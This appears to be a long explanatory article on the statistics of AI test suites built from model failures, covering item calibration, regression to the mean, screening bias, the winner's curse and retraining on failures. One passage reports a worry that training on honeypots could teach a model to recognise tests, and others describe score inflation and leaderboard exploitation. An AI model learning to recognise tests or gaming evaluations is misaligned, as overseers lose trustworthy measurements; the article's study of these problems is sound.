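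Truong and colleagues chose the Rasch model. The two- and three-parameter versions predicted held-out answers no better, probably because 172 models were too few to estimate the extra parameters. In a companion post, they note that Rasch ability and the average score rank models identically when all of them answer the same questions, so calibration is unnecessary in that case. It becomes useful when models answer different sets of questions, as they do whenever a suite grows between rounds.

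Predicted difficulties can also help generate questions of a chosen difficulty, which testers have wanted to do for decades. The 1995 Education Week article described computer-written questions at ETS as being at an early stage, feasible in mathematics but not in verbal subjects. Truong and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B, to write a question for a given target difficulty. They gave the model a higher reward the closer its question's predicted difficulty was to the target.

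According to Truong and colleagues' slides, the average error was 0.12 on the training data and 0.15 on new data, about a tenth of the error without the difficulty predictor. The weakness is that the generator learns to satisfy the predictor, so it can write a question that the predictor rates as hard but that models answer easily. The mistake can be found only by having models answer the question. One sample question in the slides is about how a chemical reaction's rate depends on temperature. Two of its four options are the same formula, which is the correct answer.

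Truong and colleagues are more cautious in their 2026 roadmap, writing that the gap between target and actual difficulty "remains substantial". They consider difficulty prediction feasible for reading comprehension and multiple-choice factual questions, but untested for complex tasks such as multi-step reasoning and interactive work. The shop's kettle items are interactive, and a predictor given only the customer's message would assign the same difficulty to two items that differ only in their order dates.

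### Where the analogy breaks

Educational testers select from items that many people have already answered, while a team building a failure-grown suite writes an item because one model failed. That one answer gives little information about the item's difficulty. The information formula applies to difficulty as well as ability, so an answer from a test-taker of known ability gives as much information about an item's difficulty as an answer to an item of known difficulty gives about ability. With a discrimination of 1, that is at most 0.25 per answer.

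| Models that answer the item | Smallest possible standard error of its difficulty |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 0.37 |
| 200 | 0.14 |

These errors assume the best case, in which every model's ability is known and matches the item's difficulty. With one answer, the estimate of an item's difficulty has an error of two standard deviations of ability. With answers from the shop's three versions of its agent, the error would be 1.2, too large to tell an average item from a hard one. In their 2025 study, Truong and colleagues discarded any question that fewer than 30 models had answered.

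If every model in the group fails an item, the data can't set an upper limit on its difficulty. The estimate then depends on the spread of difficulties the statistician assumed in advance. This is common for new items in a suite grown from a leading model's failures.

Adding models helps less than their number suggests. Of the roughly 3,600 models in one of Li and colleagues' experiments, 321 belonged to the Mixtral family. If models in a family share a base model and much of their training data, they will often fail the same items, and all 321 may provide little more information than a handful of independent models.

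Another problem is that two models from different families may have equal overall ability but different chances of answering the same item correctly, because their developers trained them on different data. Testers call this differential item functioning. In the roadmap, Truong and colleagues warn that it is especially relevant to AI because models vary far more than a typical group of human examinees. They also stress that ability estimates are independent of the chosen items only if the statistical model is right.

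Li and colleagues tested whether calibration holds for an unseen model family by calibrating without any Mixtral models and then testing only those. Under the strictest stopping rule, the typical error in estimated ability rose only from 0.084 to 0.091. This is encouraging for broad public benchmarks, but it is weaker evidence for a suite built around one agent's particular weaknesses.

Answers to variants aren't independent, as the formula assumes, because a model tends to pass or fail them together. The formula counts five kettle variants as five independent answers, so the reported standard error will be too small. An adaptive test could also spend several questions on the same family, because variants of similar difficulty look equally informative. The military's test has a mild version of this problem in general science, so it balances questions from life science, physical science and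 chemistry.

The most serious difference is that a developer who retrains on stored failures after the test deliberately gives the model those items, whereas ETS tried to keep test-takers from seeing its questions in advance. Exposure control can't fix this, because it limits how many test-takers see an item, and the developer already has the whole bank in a file.

The roadmap leaves this case out by assuming that ability changes through learning or further training, "not through strategic optimization of the evaluation instrument itself". It acknowledges that developers may do this when the stakes are high, and it compares leaked benchmark questions to teaching to the test. But a developer can't use its models to work out how much of a higher score comes from familiarity.

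An adaptive test can also differ from a regression suite in purpose. It estimates overall ability, so it skips items that the model will almost certainly pass. Li and colleagues, for example, removed every question that more than 95% of their models answered correctly. A regression suite consists of the items an adaptive test would skip, so no ability score can replace it.

It's also unclear how far the approach applies to safety tests. The roadmap excludes them because the right response depends on context and values, yet it uses AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark with 4,985 items, to show that about 31 adaptively chosen items can reach a reliability of 95%. Calibration can make such a score more precise, but it can't show whether the grader applies the right policy. OpenAI had to read the responses to correct a test that counted permitted translations of hateful text as failures.

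### What carries over

AI developers have one advantage over educational testers. A person who tries out a new question may remember it, but a stored model doesn't change when it takes a test. A team can keep a panel of old models, preferably from several families, and run every new item on them before any model trains on it. The panel can include more models than the team has ever built, since many companies publish models that anyone can download.

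Suppose the shop runs its 52 items on 30 such models. An item that 29 of them pass belongs in the regression suite. If no model passes an item, the team should check that it is solvable before calling it hard. If the weaker models pass an item and the stronger ones fail it, the team should first check the grader and the answer key for errors. Items that about half the panel passes are the most useful for comparing models of similar ability. Thirty models are only enough to sort items roughly, but the managers can learn more from a rough sort than from a percentage on a suite of unknown difficulty.

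The check for suspicious items has the best evidence behind it. Truong and colleagues describe earlier work that applied standard tests of item quality to nine AI benchmarks. When people reviewed the flagged questions, up to 84% had real faults, such as ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key.

Their most dramatic example is less convincing. They report that removing 8.8% of GSM8K's questions raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 80.9% to 94.6% and moved it from ninth of 11 models to second. Even if DeepSeek-R1 had failed every removed question, the removal could have raised its score only to 88.7% (80.9/91.2), so something else, perhaps a change in grading, must have contributed.

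Developers can follow the GRE in treating an item's secrecy as temporary. The shop should record which versions of its agent have trained on each item. It should also keep whole failure families out of training, because a held-out kettle item is of limited use if the agent has studied four others that call for the same rule. Private items that leak or that have guided many choices between versions should be replaced, and the shop should run the replacements on the panel first. Testers also check whether an item in use has become easier, and they repeat some items to link one year's scale to the next. Both practices depend on items that the test-takers haven't studied.

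## Whether a suite built from one model's failures can rank other models

If the online shop considers switching its support agent to another company's model and tests both on its existing suite, the new model could score much higher without being any better. The 12 kettle items are in the suite because the shop's current agent made the original mistakes, and no items come from the new model's failures.

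### A worked example

Suppose a team has 10,000 prompts, and model A has a real weakness on 100 of them, where it fails half the time. On the other 9,900 it fails one time in a hundred, more or less by accident. The team runs every prompt once and keeps each one that model A fails. On average, that gives 50 failures from those 100 prompts and 99 from the rest, so only about a third of the 149 items reflect a real weakness.

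Model A failed all 149 items, because that is how they got into the suite. If the team now reruns the same model without changing anything, it fails about 25 of the 50 weak items and one of the other 99. That is 26 failures, or 17%, so the score has risen from zero to 83% with no change to the model. Statisticians call this regression to the mean: an extreme result is usually partly luck, and the luck doesn't repeat. A team that had retrained the model between the two runs would probably credit the training. (Luck also inflates the score of the best of many checkpoints.)

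Model B is as good as model A and also has 100 weak prompts that it fails half the time, but they are unrelated to A's. For model B, the 149 items are no different from a random sample, so it fails about two of them, or 1.5%. On this suite, model A appears to fail almost 12 times as often as model B. This is the bias against the source model that Bowman and Dahl warned about, and rerunning the suite won't average it out.

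Rerunning each failure before adding it to the suite helps with the first problem. The team can run each of the 149 failures four more times and keep only those that model A fails at least twice more. This takes 596 extra runs and leaves about 34 items, nearly all of them real weaknesses. The team should then take its baseline from fresh runs, because model A failed the remaining items in about 71% of the runs used to select them but will fail them only 50% of the time from now on.

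This cleaner suite is even more unfair to model A, because removing the accidental failures leaves a higher proportion of tests that target model A's weaknesses. Model B still fails 1.5% of the suite, so model A now appears to fail 34 times as often.

The team can reduce the bias by pooling failures from several models. The table gives expected failure rates on a fresh run, assuming the models are equally good and have unrelated weaknesses.

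| What the team keeps | Items | Model A | Model B | A newcomer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's failures from one run | 149 | 17% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| A's failures that recur | 34 | 50% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Failures of A or B, one run each | 296 | 9% | 9% | 1.5% |
| Failures of any of ten models, including A and B | 1,394 | 3% | 3% | 1.5% |

When the suite includes both models' failures, A and B tie, as they should. But a new model that supplied no items still looks far better than either, and even with ten source models it appears to fail half as often as they do. Pooling therefore works well for comparing the models that supplied the failures, but only partly corrects comparisons with other models.

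Real models' weaknesses overlap, which reduces the bias. If model B shared half of A's weak prompts, it would fail about 9% of A's original suite instead of 1.5%. The size of the bias in practice depends on how much the models' weaknesses overlap, which researchers have to measure.

### Phang's filtering experiment

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) made the most thorough measurement in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They tested 18 language models with 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters, all tiny and obsolete by today's standards. Unlike later studies, they could use every model as the filter in turn and see how the ranking changed.

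They started from four existing datasets and removed the easy items with an algorithm called AFLite. The filtering model, after a little training on the task, turns each item into a list of numbers. The algorithm then trains many simple classifiers on random portions of the training data, using only those numbers. If enough of the classifiers label an item correctly, the algorithm deletes it as too easy. It repeats this until it finds few items to delete. In most cases, the first pass removed more than half of the items.

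MNLI and SNLI test natural language inference, which Adversarial NLI later made harder. The other two datasets, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, are multiple-choice tests of common sense. Phang and colleagues trained all 18 models on each task, separately from the filtering, and scored them on every filtered version of the datasets.

Stronger filters made the items harder for nearly every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set. After filtering with the strongest model, a version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, while random guessing would score about 33%. The common-sense tests also became harder, but most models stayed well above chance. The weakest models, however, did slightly better on three of the four datasets as the filter got stronger, perhaps because weak filters mostly keep items on which weak models' simple rules of thumb fail.

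The order of the models was much less stable. On MNLI and SNLI, strong filters changed it drastically. On the common-sense tests, stronger models still tended to score higher, but the exact order depended on the filter. Phang and colleagues suggest that either filtered data is unreliable for comparing models or the scores had bunched so close to chance that a few lucky answers could change the order. Bunching seems to explain much of the instability. Before filtering, the seven best models were within 1.7 points of one another on MNLI, so small changes in score could reorder them. The same seven were spread over 13 points on Cosmos QA, where the order held up better.

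When each model was tested on items filtered by its own base model (the same pretrained network before any training on the task), almost all of them fell in the ranking, usually by several places, and none rose. Bunching can't explain this, because random reshuffling would have moved some of the middling models up. The filter and the tested model had separate training on the task, so the disadvantage must come from what the base model had already learned. It would therefore probably persist in a developer's next version if that version starts from the same base, while a competitor's model would not have it.

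The filtered sets also contained too many items on which people disagreed. Five annotators had labelled each validation item in MNLI and SNLI, and an item was accepted if at least three agreed. Stronger filters left items with lower agreement, while people agreed strongly about the items removed in the first pass, whichever model did the filtering. Some of the disputed items may be difficult, some ambiguous and some mislabelled, and Phang and colleagues couldn't tell which. They argue that such items can still be useful if a model has to predict how people's answers would divide. Marking the model right or wrong against a three-to-two majority is a poor use of them.

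### The smaller tests on human-written attacks

Filtering an existing dataset isn't quite the same as growing a suite, so Phang and colleagues also tried Adversarial NLI and AdversarialQA, two datasets in which people had written items to fool a particular model. AdversarialQA comes from the *Beat the AI* experiment and has separate question sets aimed at three different models.

Researchers trained models only on ordinary data, then tested them on the adversarial items. On the first round of Adversarial NLI, which targeted BERT, about half of the models did no better than chance, but the stronger ones were clearly above it. On the second and third rounds, which targeted RoBERTa, only the largest DeBERTa models beat chance, and RoBERTa itself scored markedly below it. Random guessing would get about a third of the items right, so a score below that suggests that the items had captured RoBERTa's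 particular mistakes.

AdversarialQA gave broadly similar results: stronger target models led to questions that were harder for all models. But only two of the target models were among the 18 that Phang and colleagues tested, and they rightly decline to draw a firm conclusion from two cases. They advise researchers to test many models and not to judge a dataset's difficulty by the score of the model that helped to make it.

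### Benchmarks screened against named models

Modern benchmark builders often screen questions against several leading models, partly to avoid targeting any one of them. Outsiders can look for both effects in the published scores, though none of these benchmarks was a controlled experiment.

The best-known case is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed the model screening and went to human reviewers. The screening models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, with two more OpenAI models for questions without images. All of them had to get a short-answer question wrong for it to pass, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, in case it had guessed.

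During screening, o1 had failed every short-answer question in the exam, yet it scored 8.0% on the finished version. Multiple-choice questions make up 24% of the exam, and some of those points may come from ones that o1 had already answered correctly in screening. The rest looks like regression to the mean. Phan and colleagues attribute the non-zero scores to randomness in the models' answers and warn that small gains near zero are weak evidence of progress.

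Bias against the screening models is harder to find in these scores. Grok 2, which had no part in the screening, scored 3.0%, between GPT-4o at 2.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 4.1%. On the text-only questions, o3-mini scored 13.4% and o1 scored 7.8%, probably because o3-mini was better at mathematics rather than because screening had handicapped o1. Its lead comes mostly from mathematics (18.6% against 7.4%) and physics, and it trails o1 in the humanities, whereas a handicap from screening should have shown up across most subjects.

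The exam also has many disputed items, as Phang's results suggest it would. Reviewers didn't have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. In an audit after the organisers had removed or revised suspect questions, experts still disagreed with the official answers to an estimated 15.4% of the public set. The screening may not have caused this disagreement, because very advanced questions are hard to check anyway.

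SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, had a more lenient rule. Annotators saw answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question if at least one was wrong (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). The OpenAI team then used Anthropic's models as a "sanity check" that the questions weren't hard only for its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 35.0 and GPT-4o scored 38.4 on a measure that combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

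This shows that the questions are hard for other companies' models too. It can't rule out bias, because nobody knows how the two models would have compared on questions the annotators had not screened, where GPT-4o might have led by ten points.

A later revision of SimpleQA comes closer to a before-and-after comparison. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions by removing duplicates, errors and overrepresented topics. When choosing among several questions, they preferred to keep one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. At the end they discarded questions that all three had answered correctly. They published each model's score on the new set and its change from the old one.

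| Model | Link to the screening models | Old set | New set | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Screening model | 38.4 | 34.9 | −3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Later model from the same company | 32.3 | 28.3 | −4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Later model from the same company | 23.1 | 18.7 | −4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Later model from the same company | 29.6 | 28.2 | −1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Later model from the same company | 55.1 | 55.6 | +0.5 |
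| o4-mini | Later model from the same company | 20.5 | 23.4 | +2.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | None | 31.9 | 33.3 | +1.4 |

Of the 13 models tested, only GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 did significantly worse on the new questions than on the old ones. GPT-4o was used in the screening, and the two Claude models are close successors of another model that was. Their lower scores changed the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4 fell behind o4-mini, and Claude Opus 4 lost its narrow lead over DeepSeek R1.

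This is suggestive, but the two Gemini models also follow a screening model, and their scores barely changed. Haas and colleagues made many other changes, including dropping almost a third of the remaining questions at one stage because the source websites restrict AI companies' use of their content. They don't attribute the individual losses to the screening. Selection may have lowered some models' scores by three or four points, enough to matter when models are ranked closely but not when the gap is large.

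*JMedEthicBench* (2026) presents a Japanese-language safety test on medical ethics and checks it for this kind of bias. The test uses harmful requests that at least two of five model families had refused, so any bias should favour those families. The 15 models from those families did not score significantly higher than three models from other families (p = 0.30), but with only three outside models, the comparison could easily have missed a real advantage. Claude and GPT models scored far above the outside models, while Gemini and DeepSeek models scored below them, which is hard to explain by screening alone.

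The builders also tested whether models do better on conversations written by a model from their own family. After adjusting for each model's average score and each question's difficulty, they found that Claude models scored 1.11 points lower, on a ten-point scale, on conversations written by a Claude model. Gemini and Qwen models showed no clear difference. So having a model help write a test can lower the scores of other models in its family, even when nobody selects items because those models failed them.

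The clearest recent measurement of regression to the mean runs in the opposite direction, from success to failure. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) reports that when Haiku, Anthropic's small model, retried problems it had solved once, it got 59% of them wrong on the AIME mathematics contest and 83% wrong on Humanity's Last Exam. If a team moves an item into a regression suite after a single lucky pass, the next failure will look like an old fault returning, even though the model could never reliably do the task.

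### Conversations that users have flagged

Developers face the same problem when they compare a new model with its predecessor. In its GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI reports a test on conversations that users of its earlier models had flagged for factual errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, and its responses contained an error 3% less often. The figures differ so much because GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response.

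In *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on that card, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that such a test should in theory give "a small edge to any new model", because it consists of existing failures. He adds that the larger number of claims works against GPT-5.5, and he isn't sure the result shows a general improvement.

The more weaknesses the two models share, the smaller the edge. In the worked example, a model that shares half of model A's weak prompts and is no better overall still fails 46% less often on A's failures. Successive models from one company may well share more than half. Even so, selection alone could plausibly account for a 3% fall in responses with errors. Similar caution applies to the Production Benchmarks, for the same reason.

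OpenAI could check this by running the test in reverse. After release, it could collect conversations in which users flag GPT-5.5's errors and give those to GPT-5.4. If GPT-5.4 beats GPT-5.5 on this set by about as much as it trails on the first, the apparent improvement is mostly selection. If GPT-5.5 does about as well as GPT-5.4 even on this set, it is more accurate.

### When a biased suite is still useful

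Defenders of suites built from one model's failures can point out that, in Phang's study, filtering with stronger models made items harder for nearly all models, not only the ones that did the filtering. If models mostly share their weaknesses, collecting one model's failures is an easy way to find items that are hard for the others too.

In the worked example, suppose an improved model has the same 100 weak prompts as model A but fails them a quarter of the time. Across all 10,000 prompts, it should fail 124 times instead of 149. If both models ran every prompt once, the gap would be about 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. In a fresh run of the 149 stored failures, the improved model fails about 13 or 14 items and model A fails 26, a gap of about 2.6 standard errors. The small suite is better at detecting the improvement, but it makes a 17% reduction in failures look like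 a halving.

This improved model fails about 9% of the suite, but so does the model that is no better than A and shares only half of its weaknesses. A team therefore can't tell from the suite whether a model is better than A or just has different weaknesses. To find out, the team needs either a sample that neither model influenced or a second suite built from the other model's failures.

A win by the source model, or by a close relative, is much easier to interpret than a loss. For example, OpenAI discarded some tasks that its internal models got right when it built its science benchmark, FrontierScience, and says it expects the test to be "somewhat biased against these models relative to others". GPT-5.2 still came first in the initial tests reported in *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), with 77% on the olympiad questions and 25% on the research questions. If the selection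 did handicap GPT-5.2, its real lead was larger than the measured one. If it had finished a few points behind a competitor, nobody could have told whether the competitor was better.

Rankings among models whose failures were not used to build the suite are harder to judge. Phang's common-sense results suggest that large differences between these models usually remain, while the MNLI results show that small ones may not. A model can also rank lower because it resembles the source model, even if its developer had no part in building the test.

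The simplest fair way for the shop to choose is to draw 10,000 past conversations at random and run both companies' models on all of them, with a copy of the database for any lookups. The shop can compare the two models by their failure counts from this run. If each fails about 1.5% of the time, the shop could detect a difference of roughly a third of a percentage point. It can then keep both models' failures as new test items, so that whichever model it chooses starts with a suite that includes that model's weaknesses.

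## Whether retraining on the failures repairs the weakness or only the test

When the online shop retrains its agent on stored failures, the score on those failures will almost certainly rise. The agent may have learned to find the order a customer describes or only to recognise a dozen conversations about kettles, and the score would rise in either case.

### Three ways to inflate a score

The most obvious way to repair only the test is to train on its items. An agent trained on the original kettle conversation can repeat the right refund without having learned any rule about orders. Keeping the test items out of the training data prevents this.

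A developer can also train on variants that come from the same generator as the test. Suppose a language model writes six kettle variants, and the shop trains on four and tests on two. If the customer names the broken product in her first sentence in all six, the agent can pass by refunding the first product it reads about. This shortcut fails when real customers mention another product first, as they often do, but the two held-out variants won't expose it because they follow the same pattern as the training variants.

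Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* raises a related worry about honeypots, which are test scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. Training on honeypots, or on examples that look like them, might make a model better at recognising tests.

The score can also rise when nobody trains on anything resembling the test. A developer usually has many candidate models, such as checkpoints from one training run or versions with different instructions, and releases the one with the best score, which is partly due to luck.

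### The best of many candidates

Suppose a team tests 100 candidates on 500 items, and every candidate has a true pass rate of 80%. The standard error of one candidate's score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.79 percentage points. The largest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The top candidate will therefore score about 84.5%, which is 4.5 points above its true rate (1.79 × 2.51). With ten candidates the excess would be about 2.8 points, and with 1,000 about 5.8.

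This assumes that the candidates' errors are independent. Checkpoints from one run fail many of the same items, so their scores rise and fall together and luck inflates the winner's score less. If the correlation between any two candidates' scores is ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 would halve it to about 2.2 points. When candidates differ in quality, picking the one with the highest score is still sensible, but the team shouldn't report that score as the winner's pass rate.

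Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction called SIREN. After a search for good prompts ends, SIREN freezes the shortlist and randomly splits a pool of questions that the search never used into two halves. Scores on one half determine each prompt's weight, and the weighted average of scores on the other half gives the estimate. SIREN averages the estimates from ten such splits and calculates a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the selection and the scoring.

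They tried it on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with 11 open models, two search methods and four search budgets. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, of three ways to report the result. Errors are relative to a reference that Zhang and colleagues computed from 100,000 random splits.

| Subject and search method | Best score on the whole pool | Best on one half, scored on the other | SIREN |
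| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

SIREN looks almost perfect when compared with a reference that uses SIREN's own weighting rule, which barely favors better prompts. At the setting used in these experiments, a prompt that scores 40% gets only about 10% more weight than one that scores 30%. The reference is therefore close to the average of the shortlist, and much of the "error" in the first column is the difference between the best prompt and an average one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the other methods' errors partly come from using a different rule than the reference.

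The middle column is more useful to a team that will deploy a single winner, because its scores come from picking the best prompt on one half of the questions and testing it on questions not used to pick it. The first column is 0.7 to 0.9 points higher, and that gap is a better estimate of how much reusing the questions inflated the score. For example, the model Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% on mathematics with its default prompt. At one DSPy budget, the best tuned prompt scored 21.4% on the whole pool, repeated splitting gave 21.1%, and SIREN gave 19.3%. A team planning to deploy that prompt should expect about 21.1%.

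### When a held-out set is used again and again

The same problem arises when a developer tests one model after another on the same held-out items. The first score is a fair estimate, but if the developer uses it to decide what to change, the next model depends on the held-out items even though it never trained on them.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed revealing less about the held-out set. Its algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a model's average scores on the training data and the held-out data. If the two are close, for example within about one percentage point, the developer sees only the training score. Otherwise, the developer sees the held-out score with some random noise added. The algorithm limits how many times this second case can occur and stops answering once the limit is reached. A developer can safely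 query a held-out set of n items a number of times exponential in n, provided that they overfit only a limited number of times.

In *The Ladder* (2015), Blum and Hardt designed a simpler rule for public competitions, under which the competition releases a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin and otherwise repeats the old score. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the idea behind this rule the "leaderboard principle", meaning that a researcher cares only whether a model improved on the previous best.

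Blum and Hardt showed how an attacker can exploit a leaderboard without such a rule. The attacker submits random answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, keeps the submissions that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. With 4,000 hidden answers and 400 submissions, the vote should score about 57% on those questions but only 50% on any others. The possible error of an ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of submissions, whereas under the Ladder it grows only with a power of the logarithm of that number.

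A developer can apply the Ladder privately by having one person hold the test items and report only clear improvements. The version of the Ladder that sets its own margin uses the standard error of the difference between the two models' scores. If two models give different results on 10% of 500 items, the margin is about 1.4 points, so the new model would have to fix at least eight more items than it breaks before that person reported a new score.

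The danger can be smaller in practice. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a contest on judging photo quality, run by the competition company Kaggle, and found little overfitting. The best submissions tended to fail on the same photos, so there was less luck to exploit. Blum and Hardt also note that people who check only whether a new submission clearly beats their last one are already following something like the Ladder.

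Both guarantees assume that the held-out items are a random sample. For a suite of collected failures, they can at best ensure that a score holds for other failures collected the same way. They don't cover ordinary use or items the model has trained on. To find out what retraining does beyond the test, researchers have had to train models and evaluate them on other tasks.

### Question writers assigned at random

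*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-controlled early experiment. The researchers randomly assigned 741 paid workers to three groups, all writing questions about short Wikipedia passages. One group tried to fool a BERT model, another tried to fool an ELECTRA model, and the third worked without a model. All three groups had the same passages and base pay, but workers facing a model earned an extra 15 cents for each question it got wrong. The study took seven months and cost about $50,000.

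The BERT comparison used three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. One contained only questions that had fooled BERT. Another was a random sample of questions from people trying to fool it, whether or not they succeeded. The third contained questions from people working without a model. Each set had the same number of questions from each passage, so neither the topics nor the amount of data could explain a difference.

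The table shows how RoBERTa did after training on each set. The figures are the percentage of answers that exactly matched the answer key.

| Test | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on attempts to fool BERT | Trained on ordinary questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New questions that fooled BERT | 49.2 | 48.0 | 42.9 |
| Older questions written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
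| DROP | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| SQuAD | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| NewsQA | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| TriviaQA | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |
| SearchQA | 15.3 | 17.0 | 24.9 |

Training on adversarial questions improved results on adversarial tests, including older ones that other researchers had collected. It also helped on DROP, whose builders had likewise kept only questions that models got wrong. On most other tests, ordinary questions made better training data. Kaushik and colleagues used 12 outside datasets, and when they trained BERT, ordinary questions gave significantly better results than adversarial ones on nine of them, and by more than ten points on six.

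The middle column matters most for a team that stores failures. Training on successful and failed attempts together usually worked better than training on successful ones alone. A set of only failures left out questions that the model still needed to practise.

In a sample of 1,130 ordinary questions, 148 began with "when", compared with 50 in a sample of 1,130 questions that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at dates, so workers earned little by asking about them. A model trained on the questions that fooled BERT therefore gets less practice with dates, even though real users will keep asking about them.

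Training on the new questions together with 23,100 existing ones, instead of on the new ones alone, reduced the harm but didn't always remove it. RoBERTa scored 58.2 on SQuAD when the added questions were those that fooled BERT, 65.3 when they were all kinds of attempts to fool it, successful or not, and 66.6 when they were new ordinary questions. Mixing failures with ordinary data is safer than training on failures alone, but a developer should still include the attempts that the model got right.

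### Twenty rounds

In Kaushik's study, workers attacked models that never changed. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, asked whether the results would improve over many more rounds if the model was retrained along the way. To make 20 rounds feasible, they limited the task to ten passages. Workers wrote statements that either followed from a passage or didn't. One group wrote without a model, another tried to fool a fixed RoBERTa model, and a third tried to fool one that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements per round, or 11,000 in total, and other workers checked the labels.

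The main test had 979 statements about the same ten passages. Experts wrote them without a model, so the statements weren't selected because a model had failed on them. Training on ordinary statements produced the most accurate model in the first four rounds, but that advantage then disappeared. By the end, the model trained on attacks against the updated version was the most accurate, at 84.4%, and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements. People scored 93.2%.

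The gain also carried over to a different model. ALBERT, which the workers had never attacked, scored 83.1% after training on the ordinary statements, 84.6% after training on the attacks on the fixed model, and 85.8% after training on the attacks on the updated one. Attacks cost about twice as much per example, but Wallace and colleagues considered them the better value over many rounds. The attacks on the updated model were more varied, and their sentences grew more complex as the model improved.

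The two studies seem to disagree about whether adversarial training helps on non-adversarial tests, but they used different kinds of test. Kaushik's tests were nearly all outside datasets, while Wallace's experts wrote theirs about passages for which the model already had around 700 training examples each. On the two outside datasets Wallace and colleagues tried, models trained on each of the three training sets performed similarly, and none did noticeably better than the model they had started with.

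The number of rounds also matters. Kaushik and colleagues ran the equivalent of one, and in Wallace's results ordinary data did better in the early rounds. Wallace and colleagues also kept every statement that passed the label check, whether or not it had fooled the model, so their training data resembled Kaushik's mixture of successes and failures more than Kaushik's set of failures alone.

Wallace's result is fairly encouraging for the shop, whose agent faces similar requests about the same catalogue every day. Retraining on many rounds of varied attacks could improve how the agent handles those requests. Neither study suggests that the improvement would carry over to a very different business.

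### The theory of repeated rounds

In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) studied mathematically how far the loop of collecting a model's failures and retraining on them can reduce its error on a fixed population of cases if everyone does their job well.

Their training procedure always produces a model with an error rate of at most ε on the data it receives. After each round, annotators find every case in the population that the new model gets wrong. The next model trains on an equal mixture of the original data and each earlier model's failures. The final answer is the majority vote of all the models.

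With three models, the combined error can fall from order ε to order ε². The argument is short if the original data match the population:

- The first model fails on a share ε of all cases.
- Those failures make up half of the second model's training mixture. To keep its error on the whole mixture below ε, the second model can fail at most 2ε of them. The first two models therefore fail together on at most 2ε × ε = 2ε² of all cases.
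- The first model's failures and the second model's failures each make up a third of the third model's mixture, so it can fail at most 3ε of either group. It fails together with the first model on at most 3ε² of all cases. Since the second model can fail on up to 2ε of the population, it fails together with the second on at most 6ε².

The majority vote is wrong only when at least two models are wrong, so its error is at most 2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε². If ε is 1%, the vote is wrong at most 0.11% of the time. If the original data differ from the population, the bound grows with that difference.

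More rounds may not help. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for any number of rounds, some population and some sequence of models obeying the rules will leave an error of at least ε²/8. This happens because a model can forget how to handle earlier failures. In an equal mixture of 20 parts, each old set of failures is 5% of the data, so a model that is allowed an error of 5% could get every case in one of those sets wrong.

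This worst case doesn't mean that every loop stalls after three rounds. To see how often stalling happens, Shirali and colleagues simulated the process 100 times on a dataset of small images and 50 times on SNLI, a language dataset. They kept only examples that a base model had classified correctly, so a perfect score was possible. The combined error still levelled off above zero.

Wrong labels make the outcome worse because mislabelled items accumulate among a good model's failures, and the loop then trains on them. If 5% of yes-or-no items have random labels, and the model also fails on correctly labelled items amounting to 1% of the total, the randomly labelled items will make up about 71% of its recorded failures and 38% of the next training mixture. By the theorem, when the share of random labels is greater than ε, they can take up a substantial part of the mixture over many rounds.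 Retraining on such a suite mostly teaches the model to reproduce errors in the answer key.

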